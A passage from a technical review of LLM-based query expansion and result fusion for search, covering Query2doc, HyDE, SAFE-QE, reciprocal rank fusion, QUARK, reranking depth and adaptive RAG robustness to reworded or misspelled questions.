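When the model lacked the answer, Query2doc and keyword expansion still improved BM25 on "how" questions in MS MARCO, but not on "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues explain that an invented answer to a "who" question usually contains a name, and BM25 gives rare names a high weight even when they are wrong. Instructions for how to do something seldom depend on a single name.

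GaQR was the safest method for unfamiliar queries with BM25. It left the MS MARCO score unchanged where Query2doc lowered it, probably because rewording a question doesn't require knowing the answer. It gained less than Query2doc on familiar queries and still lowered Contriever's score on MS MARCO.

The unfamiliar MS MARCO queries were also easier for BM25. Without expansion, it scored 0.272 on them and 0.201 on the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar queries had less room for improvement. This could explain a smaller gain, but not why the score fell. On NQ and TriviaQA, the exact-match rule may also have classed some correct answers as unknown because the model phrased them differently.

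Abe and colleagues probably used a different version of Contriever from the one Gao and colleagues tested, which would explain why they found losses where Gao and colleagues reported large gains. The original Contriever scored 0.206 on MS MARCO in Yao and colleagues' tests. Abe and colleagues' version scored 0.441 on the unfamiliar queries and 0.386 on the familiar ones, which suggests it was fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Such a retriever already handles short questions well, and adding a passage makes them less like the queries it was trained on.

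### When the model picks one meaning

Abe and colleagues divided the queries in three datasets into low and high ambiguity by how many meanings each query had. AmbigDocs contains questions about names that several people, places or things share. They counted two or three meanings as low and four or more as high. In AmbigQA, a broader set of ambiguous questions, they counted one meaning as low and more than one as high. The third dataset, from the TREC Web Track of 2009 to 2012, contains search topics with subtopics, and they counted four or more subtopics as high.

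Recall@100 is the most useful measure here because it shows whether the search still finds documents for all the meanings. These are the changes after Query2doc, in percentage points:

| Dataset | BM25, high | BM25, low | Contriever, high | Contriever, low | E5, high | E5, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs | 0.0 | +1.8 | −25.5 | −17.0 | −31.4 | −25.6 |
| TREC Web | −13.9 | −5.4 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −9.3 | −3.8 |
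| AmbigQA | +13.1 | +16.6 | +5.4 | +6.3 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The highly ambiguous queries did worse in every pair, although the gaps on AmbigQA are small. Only 23% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions contain a name that could refer to more than one thing. Many of the others leave out a detail such as the date, and the documents for their different answers may be very similar.

The TREC Web results show most clearly how expansion can narrow a search. With BM25, Query2doc raised nDCG@10 by about 0.14 for both groups, but recall@100 fell by 13.9 points for the more ambiguous group. This would happen for "jaguar speed" if a passage about the car brought better car pages to the top and pushed the cat pages out of the first 100 results.

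Abe and colleagues took the AmbigDocs queries with at least four meanings and ranked the meanings by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, for the most popular meanings. With both BM25 and Contriever, it became less effective as the meanings became rarer. Only the combination of GaQR and BM25 beat the unexpanded query at every level of popularity.

Ambiguity isn't the main reason for the dense retrievers' losses on AmbigDocs, since Contriever also lost 17 points on the less ambiguous queries. But even these queries have two or three meanings, so AmbigDocs has no unambiguous queries for comparison.

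Unfamiliar and ambiguous queries need different remedies. A model may generate false claims about a name that was absent from its training data, and a model with more knowledge would do so less often. But even a model with extensive knowledge of both the animal and the car can expand the query "jaguar" with text about only the car, because the query doesn't indicate which meaning the user wants. The page-view test doesn't fully separate these two causes of failure, because a small model is also less likely to have learned a rare meaning.

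### Filtering the added words

A system can also check the expansion before using it. Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, describe a filter called SAFE-QE that requires no training. It looks for words that the language model keeps producing but the collection doesn't support:

1. The language model writes several expansions. For each candidate term t, the system records freq(t), the share of expansions that contain it.
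2. The retriever searches with the original query. The support γ(t) measures how well the top documents support the term, from 0 to 1. For a lexical search, this means whether the term appears in any of them.
3. The system drops or recombines parts of the query and generates new expansions. The share that still contain the term is ρ(t). A high value suggests that the term doesn't depend on what the user asked.
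4. Each term gets a score:

   s(t) = γ(t) − λ × ρ(t) × (1 − γ(t)) + μ × freq(t)

5. From the terms with enough support, the system selects a limited number that together cover as many of the top documents as possible, with some preference for high scores. Finally, it removes terms that appear in too few of the expansions.

Suppose λ is 1 and μ is 0.2. A word scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 if the top documents fully support it and half the expansions contain it. An invented car model with no support scores −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 if it appears in 80% of the altered expansions and half the original ones.

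The coverage rule can help keep several meanings of a query. For example, eight of the top ten pages for "jaguar speed" might be about cars and two about cats. If "engine" covers the eight car pages, adding "horsepower" would cover no new pages, while "prey" would cover the other two. But if the first search finds only car pages, the filter removes "prey" because no page supports it, a weakness it shares with pseudo-relevance feedback. Jaiswal and colleagues did not test ambiguous queries separately, so the filter's effect on them is unknown.

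On six collections, with Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) writing the expansions, SAFE-QE added between four and five unsupported terms per query, meaning terms that no document judged relevant to the query supports. Query2doc added about 28 and HyDE about 57. SAFE-QE added fewer unsupported terms mostly because it added fewer terms overall, about 10 per query compared with 43 for Query2doc and 87 for HyDE. Nearly half of the terms that SAFE-QE kept were still unsupported.

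Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the filter has no measurable cost in ranking quality, but averages of their nDCG@10 scores over the six collections show a cost with BM25:

| Retriever | No expansion | Query2doc | HyDE | SAFE-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.469 | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.509 |
| SPLADE (learned sparse) | 0.596 | 0.535 | 0.537 | 0.559 |

With BM25, SAFE-QE keeps only about half of Query2doc's gain. The SAFE-QE paper bases its conclusion on tests that combine the retrievers and leave out the two TREC collections, where Query2doc helped BM25 most. With SPLADE, SAFE-QE's filter avoids about 40% of Query2doc's loss, but leaving the query unexpanded works better. SAFE-QE also took 11 seconds and about 1,500 tokens per query, compared with 4 seconds and 78 tokens for Query2doc.

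Other methods try to prevent unsupported terms instead of removing them. *EviQE* (2026) collects passages from several searches, selects a small set and has the language model write the expansion from them. On average, this did better than the best single way of rewriting the query. Yao and colleagues trained the language model to write passages that Contriever places close to the correct document. On NQ, Contriever scored 0.433 with this model, 0.389 with a model that lacked this training and 0.254 without expansion. The retriever doesn't change, but the larger language model has to be trained.

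### Tests with stronger models

The models in Abe and colleagues' experiments are now old, and tests in 2026 used more capable ones. Bigdeli and colleagues tested ten expansion methods with GPT-4.1. The averages below are for Query2doc without examples, over eight of their nine datasets:

| Retriever | nDCG@10, original query | nDCG@10, with Query2doc |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.439 | 0.547 |
| SPLADE | 0.559 | 0.536 |
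| BGE (dense) | 0.599 | 0.622 |

The averages exclude DL-HARD because BGE's result there looks faulty. Its first 1,000 results for the original queries contained only 23% of the relevant documents, compared with 68% for BM25. A faulty baseline could therefore explain BGE's large improvement on DL-HARD, which Bigdeli and colleagues take as a sign that expansion helps with underspecified queries. BM25's improvement there, from 0.285 to 0.350, is more believable.

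Expansion with GPT-4.1 helped this dense retriever on seven of the eight datasets, a better result than Abe and colleagues found with Contriever and E5. The retriever may explain part of the difference. Zhang (2026), in *Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated*, used a smaller BGE model and a 7-billion-parameter language model. HyDE scored 0.411, while a hybrid search with the original query scored 0.457.

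How the expansion is combined with the query can matter as much as which model wrote it. In *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a newer version of SPLADE. On TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the pandemic, Query2doc raised nDCG@10 from 0.728 to 0.792. Bigdeli and colleagues found that Query2doc lowered SPLADE's score on the same dataset from 0.727 to 0.634. The difference is probably mainly because Barron and colleagues encoded the passage separately and gave the original query half the weight. Shuffling the words of the expansions made almost no difference, so the benefit came mainly from the added vocabulary.

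None of these tests separates familiar queries from unfamiliar ones as Abe and colleagues did, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. The failure has probably become less common for public facts, because newer models can answer more questions. But there is little evidence that extra knowledge still improves expansion on the standard web queries. BM25 with Query2doc expansion scored 0.692 on the TREC 2019 set using GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.687 using GPT-4.1 in 2026.

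Query expansion can still hurt retrieval from private material. Diei (2026), in *When Does Query Expansion Help Agent Memory?*, tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on questions about stored records of software agents' work. A typical question might ask how an agent fixed a particular bug, and the model can only guess the answer. Query2doc lowered a dense retriever's recall@5 from 68.5% to 59.8%. It raised BM25's from 30.1% to 34.3%, still far below the dense retriever's. These figures may somewhat understate performance, because only one stored step counted as correct even if neighbouring steps also answered the question.

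### When to expand

Expansion is worth using with BM25 when the questions concern well-known subjects and users can wait for a language model. With SPLADE, it is worth using only if the original query keeps a substantial weight. For a dense retriever trained on real queries, not expanding the query is the safer default until a test on the system's own queries shows a gain.

If a query contains a private name, a product code or a recent event, the model may have to invent the answer. Rewording the query or adding words from the collection is then less risky than writing a passage. chATLAS, the search system for the ATLAS experiment's internal documents, tried HyDE but did not deploy it.

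A single expansion of "jaguar speed" favours one meaning, usually the popular one, which may not be what the user meant. This suits a system designed to satisfy most users with the first few results. Otherwise, it is better to leave the query unchanged, search for each meaning separately or ask the user.

Choosing automatically which queries to expand is hard. Diei tried expanding a query only when the best document's similarity score was below 0.65. Low scores identified difficult queries, but not the ones that expansion would help. The rule reached a recall@5 of 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for expanding a similar share of queries at random, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule used about half as many tokens as expanding every query. On a held-out half of the queries, expansion helped 5.3% and hurt 4.2%, so even a perfect rule would have raised recall by only 5.3 percentage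 points.

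## Searching with several guesses at what the user meant

A rewritten query commits the search to one reading of what the user typed. A system can instead search with several versions of the query and merge the results. The usual merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses each document's position in the lists and ignores its scores. QUARK, a training-free method from January 2026, keeps the scores and gives the original query a fixed share of the total. On half-remembered song lyrics, it raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.652 to 0.670, using six searches and one language-model call. It made almost no difference to the best dense retriever in the same test.

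### Reciprocal rank fusion

Scores from different searches are hard to combine, which is why Apple's hybrid music search needed a carefully fitted weight. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoided the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d in list r)

The sum runs over the lists r, and in practice a document that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. The constant k is usually 60. Suppose a system searches once with the original query and once with a reworded version:

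| Document | Rank, original query | Rank, reworded query | RRF score, k = 60 | RRF score, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 40 | 0.0264 | 1.025 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 0.0308 | 0.400 |
| Z | not found | 1 | 0.0164 | 1.000 |

With k = 0, first place is worth so much that X and Z both beat Y. With k = 60, first place is worth only slightly more than fifth, and Y wins because both searches rank it fairly high. A large k therefore limits how much one bad list can harm the combined ranking.

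Cormack and colleagues chose k = 60 after merging the results of 30 configurations of one search engine. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a ranking places all the relevant documents early. The best single configuration scored 0.2016. The merged list scored 0.2072 with k = 0, 0.2145 with k = 60 and 0.2098 with k = 500, so the exact value hardly matters between about 30 and 100. They then merged rankings that research groups had submitted to four TREC evaluations. RRF beat the best submission in three of them and, in the fourth, lost only to a submission that involved human input.

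Those lists came from complete search systems answering the same query, and most were presumably decent. But perhaps only one in five guesses at the meaning of a bad query is right, so the document the user wants may appear in only one list, like Z. With k = 60, any document ranked 61st or better in both lists beats Z.

Short lists make this more extreme. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes an assistant for fluid-simulation software that searches with the original query and three rewordings, then merges the four lists by RRF with k = 60. When it needs five passages, it takes ten from each list. Each appearance in a list then adds between 1/70 and 1/61 to a passage's score, so a passage that appears in two lists always beats one that appears in only one, and rank mainly separates passages that appear in the same number of lists.

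Ignoring the scores also discards useful information when one search is much more certain than the other. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) merged BM25 with each of seven dense retrievers. Rescaling both sets of scores to 0–1 and averaging them raised the nDCG@10 of one retriever, BGE, from 0.137 to 0.172. RRF followed the same trends with smaller gains, and fusion made some already strong retrievers worse. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) recommends choosing between the two methods for each collection by testing them on a few hundred queries with known answers.

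### Adding one rewording at Dell

Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested RRF in a pipeline modelled on a production system at Dell Technologies. A language model reworded each of 115 support questions once. The system retrieved ten passages for each version, reranked each list separately and merged the two. The researchers tried three instructions for the rewording and counted how often the right support article was among the results:

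| Instruction for the rewording | Top 3, original only | Top 3, merged | Top 10, original only | Top 10, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate concisely | 37.4% | 38.3% | 51.3% | 47.8% |
| Make it precise for retrieval | 36.5% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Maximise variety | 36.5% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 44.3% |

None of the improvements in the top three is statistically significant. The losses in the top ten occur partly because the original query retrieves only ten passages, so every passage that the rewording adds to the final ten pushes one of them out. This is a fair test for a system limited to ten passages, but it provides little evidence about merging longer lists.

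The questions also favoured the original query. A program generated each of them from a support article, so they probably resembled the articles more closely than a hurried customer's question would. Medrano and colleagues did report that, for a minority of questions, the rewording found the article when the original search had missed it. Penha and colleagues likewise gained nothing by merging BM25's results for many variations of a query.

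The researchers reranked the merged list in two ways, by relevance to the original question and by relevance to the rewording. The right article came first 29.6% of the time with the original question, about the same as without fusion, but only 8% to 16% of the time with the rewording. Rewordings are reasonable for finding candidates, but the system should judge those candidates against what the user typed.

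### QUARK: keeping the original query as an anchor

Lyu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *QUARK*, apply the same principle to the retrieval score. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the query q and writes five guesses at what the user might have meant to type. It doesn't have to decide which one is right.
2. The retriever scores the documents for the original query and for each guess.
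3. Each document d gets a combined score:

   score(d) = α × S(q, d) + (1 − α) × max S(h, d)

S is the retriever's ordinary score, and the maximum runs over the guesses h. The anchoring parameter α ranges from 0, where only the guesses count, to 1, where only the original query counts.

Taking the maximum lets a document score well on one good guess, so a document in Z's position is not at a disadvantage. However, one bad guess can also lift the wrong document. Lyu and colleagues call this hypothesis hijacking, and the anchor is there to prevent it.

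One of their examples is the query "apple founder stanferd talk", from someone looking for Steve Jobs's speech at Stanford. Suppose document A is a transcript of the speech, B is a general page about talks by company founders, and C is a lecture on growing apples that matches one misguided guess almost perfectly. With α = 0.8, the scores might be:

| Document | Score for the original query | Best score for any guess | Combined score |
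|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The original query alone would put B first, and the guesses alone would put C first. Combining them puts A first, since it does reasonably well on the original query and very well on a guess. In this example, A wins for any α between about 0.11 and 0.86, so α doesn't need to be exact. At 0.9, the guesses have too little weight to move A past B.

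HyDE and Query2doc also combine a language model's text with the original query, but they do this before searching, by building a single new query. QUARK runs its searches separately and combines each document's scores afterwards.

The formula adds raw scores, which causes a problem with BM25. BM25 sums over matching words, so a guess with eight matching words can score much higher than one with four. Longer guesses therefore tend to supply the maximum score, and the same α gives the original query less influence when the guesses are long. Cosine similarities are less affected because they all lie on one scale.

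### Half-remembered song lyrics

The main experiment imitates people who search for a song by a line they don't remember correctly. The collection contains 2,179,443 lines of Chinese lyrics from 49,761 songs. Lyu and colleagues picked 5,000 lines, at most three per song, and had the language model Qwen3-Max distort each one at three levels:

- Mild: at most two small changes, such as replacing a character with one that sounds the same.
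- Moderate: two to four sound-alike errors, one or two wrong words and some reordering.
- Severe: the model keeps one or two images or emotional cues and may rewrite everything else.

The lines average about ten characters. The longest stretch that a distorted line shares with the original averages 7.4 characters at the mild level, 5.4 at the moderate level and 2.3 at the severe level.

Qwen3-Max also wrote the guesses. Its instruction presented it as a song search assistant and asked for five possible original lines, which didn't need to share any words with the query. The researchers tested BM25 and two multilingual dense retrievers, a small MiniLM model and a stronger GTE model. These are the nDCG@10 scores without and with QUARK, followed by the value of α that gave the best result:

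| Distortion | BM25 | Weaker dense retriever | Stronger dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.897 → 0.903 (0.90) | 0.891 → 0.892 (0.95) | 0.957 → 0.957 (0.99) |
| Moderate | 0.652 → 0.670 (0.80) | 0.673 → 0.713 (0.50) | 0.873 → 0.875 (0.95) |
| Severe | 0.136 → 0.145 (0.20) | 0.337 → 0.338 (0.80) | 0.508 → 0.509 (0.99) |

The guesses help most at the moderate level of distortion. Mildly distorted lines need little help, and severely distorted ones give the model too little information to guess from. At the moderate level, the weaker dense retriever gained the most. The right line entered its top ten for about 255 more of the 5,000 queries, compared with about 40 more for BM25.

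Replacing the retriever would have helped far more. At the moderate level, the stronger dense retriever without QUARK had the right line in its top ten for about 930 more queries than BM25 did. BM25 did worse than this retriever at every level, even though sound-alike errors leave much of a lyric intact for lexical search to match.

#### What the anchor contributes

Lyu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of merging, which treat the original query and the five guesses alike. With BM25 at the moderate level, the results were:

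| Merging method | nDCG@10 | Right line in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original query alone | 0.652 | 75.3% |
| Median of the six scores | 0.443 | 56.0% |
| Mean of the six scores | 0.572 | 73.2% |
| Maximum of the six scores | 0.645 | 76.7% |
| QUARK (α = 0.8) | 0.670 | 76.1% |

The mean and the median do badly because they weaken a correct guess. If only one guess in five is right, it gets a sixth of the weight in the mean and may have no effect on the median.

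Lyu and colleagues write that all these variants perform worse than QUARK. That is true on nDCG@10, but the plain maximum put slightly more of the right lines in the top ten. The anchor helps here by improving the order of the results. A system that passes its candidates to a good reranker might do just as well without the anchor, if the reranker reads the original query.

### Results on BEIR

The second experiment uses three BEIR datasets with their ordinary queries: FiQA (finance), SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (health). The table gives nDCG@10 without and with QUARK:

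| Dataset | BM25 | Weaker dense retriever | Stronger dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 0.218 → 0.235 | 0.203 → 0.209 | 0.450 → 0.459 |
| SciFact | 0.652 → 0.685 | 0.484 → 0.520 | 0.734 → 0.738 |
| NFCorpus | 0.310 → 0.319 | 0.236 → 0.267 | 0.368 → 0.376 |

Every score rises, though the stronger retriever again gains least, between 0.004 and 0.009. These queries were undistorted, so the gains show that guesses can help with normal questions too. They are weaker evidence about bad queries, because the datasets don't record how well each question expresses what its author wanted.

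### How far to trust the gains

For each combination of retriever and dataset, Lyu and colleagues tried 18 values of α on the test queries and reported the best result. The gains are therefore upper limits on what a system with α chosen in advance would achieve. Luck would have little effect on which value came out best over the 5,000 lyrics queries, but it could matter more on SciFact, which has only 300 test queries.

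The best values of α also vary widely, from 0.20 for BM25 on severely distorted lyrics to 0.99 for the stronger dense retriever on the same queries. In a live system, the degree of distortion in a query is unknown. Lyu and colleagues recommend a fixed α between 0.7 and 0.9, but they derived this range from the same test queries, and they plot the effect of α only for BM25. For the stronger dense retriever on lyrics, the best values were all above this range, so a fixed value within it would give smaller gains than those in the table and might lower the scores.

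The same choice of α weakens the claim that QUARK "never degrades performance". The values tested go up to 0.99, where the ranking is almost the original one, so when the guesses do harm, picking the best α nearly switches them off. Even so, the claim is not quite true of the reported figures. On FiQA, the weaker dense retriever's recall@1 fell from 0.201 to 0.198, a loss of about two queries, and on mildly distorted lyrics the stronger one's recall@10 fell from 0.987 to 0.986, a loss of about five.

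The lyrics test raises a larger doubt because the same language model produced both the distortions and the guesses, so it may be unusually good at undoing its own kinds of error. It may also have been trained on many of the songs and reproduced the lines from memory. Abe and colleagues found that query expansion helps less when the model lacks the knowledge to answer the query, and QUARK could have the same weakness with private documents or new songs.

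Lyu and colleagues compare QUARK with single searches and simple pooling, but not with RRF, HyDE or Query2doc, so it is unknown whether QUARK would beat Query2doc, which needs the same model call but only one search instead of six.

### Six searches and one model call

QUARK gets all five guesses from a single call to a language model, which is probably the slowest part. In Dell's test, the extra steps of fusion, including writing the rewording, added about 0.9 seconds per question. A dense search can take much less time. Abdalla and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds for their 3-billion-parameter retriever on a collection of about 10,000 documents, nearly all of it for encoding the query. A system can encode the original query and the guesses as one batch and run the searches at the same time.

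The six searches still use computing power that could serve other users. Dell's retrieval time rose by about a fifth with one extra query. QUARK's formula also needs a document's score for the original query, even when only a guess found that document. Lyu and colleagues score the whole collection for every version of the query. On a large collection, it would be more practical to take the top few hundred results from each search and compute the missing scores only for those documents.

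Cost is a smaller obstacle. A thousand queries, each with a 250-token prompt and 75 tokens of guesses, would cost about 4 cents at the gpt-oss-20b prices that chATLAS's developers list. However, Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether a small model guesses as well as the larger Qwen3-Max.

Using fewer guesses would avoid most of the searches. With BM25 on moderately distorted lyrics, nDCG@10 was 0.668 with one guess and 0.670 with five. On SciFact, it was 0.681 with one and 0.685 with five. FiQA needed two guesses to get the full benefit. On NFCorpus, one guess lowered the score from 0.310 to 0.306, while five raised it to 0.319. For most of these queries, then, the gain comes from adding one alternative to the original query, and covering more interpretations adds very little. Extra guesses might help more when a query has several real meanings, but none of the tests isolates such queries.

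Another way to save computation is to write many versions of a query and run only one. A RAG system that runs them all has to retrieve documents and write an answer for each, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of versions. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) generated 30 versions of each of 56 questions and tried to predict the best one. Simple predictors that used only the query and word statistics often chose as well as predictors that first ran each search, and the chosen versions could improve on the original question. But the version with the best search results often didn't lead to the best answer. They conclude that a RAG system should choose by expected answer quality, which a ranking score predicts poorly.

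### Retrieving deeper before reranking

Sometimes the retriever finds the right document with the original query but ranks it too low to reach the reranker. Retrieving a longer list solves this without guessing what the user meant. OBLIQ-IR, the retriever that Abdalla and colleagues built for queries about hidden properties, shows both the value and limits of a longer list.

OBLIQ-IR itself needed training. A language model described the hidden property of each document, such as the proof technique behind a maths problem, and then wrote a query that any other document with that property would satisfy. The retriever learned from these pairs. Its search depth is a separate setting that anyone can change without retraining, and the share of relevant documents it found grew greatly with depth. The collections come from Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*:

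| Task | Documents in the collection | Relevant ones in the top 100 | Relevant ones in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply a given opinion | 72,122 | 34% | 63% |
| Maths problems with the same proof technique | 3,508 | 41% | 87% |
| Prose by the same author | 10,389 | 44% | 75% |
| A vaguely remembered exchange in Congress | 213,650 | 31% | 51% |

On the maths task, the top 1,000 documents are more than a quarter of the collection, so a random selection of that size would contain about 28% of the relevant problems. This makes the rise from 41% to 87% less impressive than the result for Congress, where the top 1,000 is only 0.5% of the collection and contains half of the passages people were trying to find.

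Finding more relevant documents helps only if the reranker can pick them out. Abdalla and colleagues' reranker runs tournaments in which a 27-billion-parameter language model repeatedly selects the best documents from small groups. Reranking 100 candidates takes 65 calls and 8.2 seconds. Giving it the top 200 instead of the top 100, with the same number of tournaments, lowered nDCG@10 on the maths task by 0.010 and made no difference on the tweets, probably because the same effort was spread over twice as many documents.

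A reranker that uses less compute and reads all its candidates in one call did best on the maths task with only 20 candidates. It scored 0.170, almost the same as the tournaments, in about one second. Increasing the number of candidates to 100 lowered its score to 0.131, below the 0.140 that the retriever reached without reranking.

Better rerankers can make use of longer lists. Tchuindjo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank pools of roughly 300 candidates, after adding any relevant documents the retrievers had missed. It scored 0.273 on the maths task, compared with 0.149 for the best single search, and 0.443 when it could also read the solutions to the problems. Longer lists therefore can't remove all of the difficulty, because a maths problem's text doesn't reveal the proof technique.

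Tests on other collections give mixed results. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports that reranking 100 candidates instead of 10 raised nDCG@10 from about 0.33 to 0.40. The score rose at every step, including the last, from 50 to 100. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports that the same increase from 50 to 100 on a single benchmark roughly doubled the cost, found only eight more documents known to be relevant and brought no clear improvement.

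The best reranking depth also varies by query. Huo (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, found that many queries have a point beyond which reranking more documents stops helping or does harm. Choosing the ideal depth for each MS MARCO query would raise quality by more than 7% and cut the average depth to a fifth, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. A realistic predictor maintained quality while cutting the depth by up to two thirds, but it relies on a language model to judge the first results.

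#### One long list or several short ones

A system that can afford 100 candidates can take them all from one query or divide them among several. OBLIQ-Bench allows a rough comparison. In one set-up, Google's Gemini embedding model retrieved 100 documents with the original query. In the other, GPT-5.2 wrote four queries one after another, reading the results in between, and the same embedding model retrieved 25 documents for each. These are the shares of relevant documents found:

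| Task | One query, 100 documents | Four queries, 25 documents each |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply a given opinion | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot conversations with a given kind of error | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| Maths problems with the same proof technique | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Prose by the same author | 35.7% | 3.8% |
| A vaguely remembered exchange in Congress | 12.6% | 18.5% |

Several queries worked better for the Congress passages, where a new description can match a passage that the first one missed. They did very badly on the prose task, where the query is a piece of writing. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that turning the writing into search terms keeps its topic but loses its style, which is all that matters for this task. None of the four searches had to use the original text. Reserving one for it would have kept at least the first 25 results for that text in the pool.

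## Unclear questions put to systems that decide when to search

An ordinary RAG system searches once for every question, so unclear wording can spoil the results but can't prevent the search. In adaptive RAG, the language model decides whether to search, when, and with what words, so the wording of a question can change these decisions too. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) found in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* that a 32-billion-parameter model changed its decision to search in up to 55% of cases when people reworded questions.

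### How the model decides

Adaptive RAG is meant to skip unnecessary searches and keep irrelevant documents from the model. Jang and colleagues tested two ways of controlling the searches.

DRAGIN uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. While the model writes its answer, the system tracks how probable each token is and how much attention the model gives it. When these signals cross a set threshold, the system pauses the answer, searches, and lets the model continue with the documents it found.

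Search-o1 lets a reasoning model decide when to search, and the model can write a query at any point in its reasoning. Jang and colleagues allowed up to 5 searches for simple questions and 15 for those that need several facts. For example, the question "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?" needs at least two facts, because the model must identify the director before it can look for the child.

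Both methods are sensitive to wording because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the question. A typo in a film's title may make the model less certain, which triggers a search, or may cause it to confuse the film with another in its training data, in which case it may not search.

### Changed decisions and lower accuracy

Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD mostly ask for one fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require several. A language model and a typo program made six versions of each question: casual, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled and ungrammatical. The misspellings were much heavier than the single typo in the MS MARCO tests. For example, one question became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". Twelve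 researchers also wrote 1,200 rewrites in their own words, two for each of 600 questions.

The 55% appears to include questions for which only one of the two rewrites changed the decision. If so, a single rewrite would have changed it in between 28% and 55% of cases. Randomness in the model's output can't explain these changes, because the rate on SQuAD was 45% even at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same output every time.

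A changed decision about whether to search can lower accuracy if the model skips a search it needed, or runs one it didn't need and is misled by irrelevant documents. Jang and colleagues count a search as needed if the model answers wrongly without it. Misspelled questions produced some of the highest rates of skipping necessary searches, but these rates reached only 9.4%, so skipped searches alone can't explain the largest losses in accuracy.

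On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Search-o1 and BM25 answered 63.4% of the original questions correctly and 50.6% of the misspelled ones. The table shows QwQ-32B's accuracy on this dataset with different systems. The BM25 rows are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from those figures:

| System | Retriever | Original | Human rewrites | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
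| Ordinary RAG | BM25 | 28.6% | 22.5% | 16.7% |
| DRAGIN | BM25 | 31.8% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| DRAGIN | Contriever | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Search-o1 | BM25 | 62.2% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| Search-o1 | Contriever | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever Contriever did not solve the problem. Search-o1 lost 21% of its original accuracy to misspellings with BM25 and 23% with Contriever. But Contriever is a weak choice for this test, because typos hurt it much more than they hurt the general-purpose LLM-based retrievers that Li and colleagues tested. One of those might have done better here.

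Adaptive RAG was no more fragile than ordinary RAG in this comparison. Ordinary RAG lost 42% of its accuracy to misspellings, twice the share Search-o1 lost with the same retriever. Search-o1 was also far more accurate on the misspelled questions than ordinary RAG was on the originals.

The human rewrites are harder to interpret because they cover only 100 questions from each dataset, and the instructions allowed the writers to leave out information. Some of the loss may therefore come from missing details. Changing the sentence form did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. With Search-o1 and BM25, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 63.4% on statements and 63.7% on commands.

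#### Searches that drift apart

Later searches depend on what earlier ones found, so a small difference can grow. One question was whether *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* had the older director. A person rewrote it with a different word order and a typo. QwQ-32B's first two searches were almost identical for both versions. With the rewritten version, it was looking for a Korean film by the fourth search, although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is Ethiopian, and its last two searches found no useful document.

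Even in the run with the original question, the fourth search was for Giuliano Carnimeo, who directed neither film, though it still returned a relevant document.

Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which shorter, less predictable questions lead to drifting searches, missed documents and wrong answers. Their evidence is a series of correlations, several of them weak. The correlation between failed retrieval and the change in accuracy was −0.20, where −1 would be perfect. Some of the drift is probably chance. Rewording a question as a statement didn't lower accuracy, but it changed the number of searches per question about as much as misspelling did.

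### Losses in retrieval and losses in the answer

An unclear question can cause errors in both the retriever and the answering model, as misspellings did in the QE-RAG experiments. To improve a system, its developers need to know which of the two is failing. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* tested the retriever and the answering model separately and together, in systems that always search. GPT-4o padded the questions with redundant text or made them vaguer, and a program added typos. For example, the vaguer version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"

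These are the shares of relevant documents in the first five results:

| Dataset | Retriever | Original | Padded | Vaguer | Typos in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE (dense) | 64.6% | 55.1% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| HotpotQA | BGE (dense) | 71.8% | 66.9% | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8% | 44.7% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
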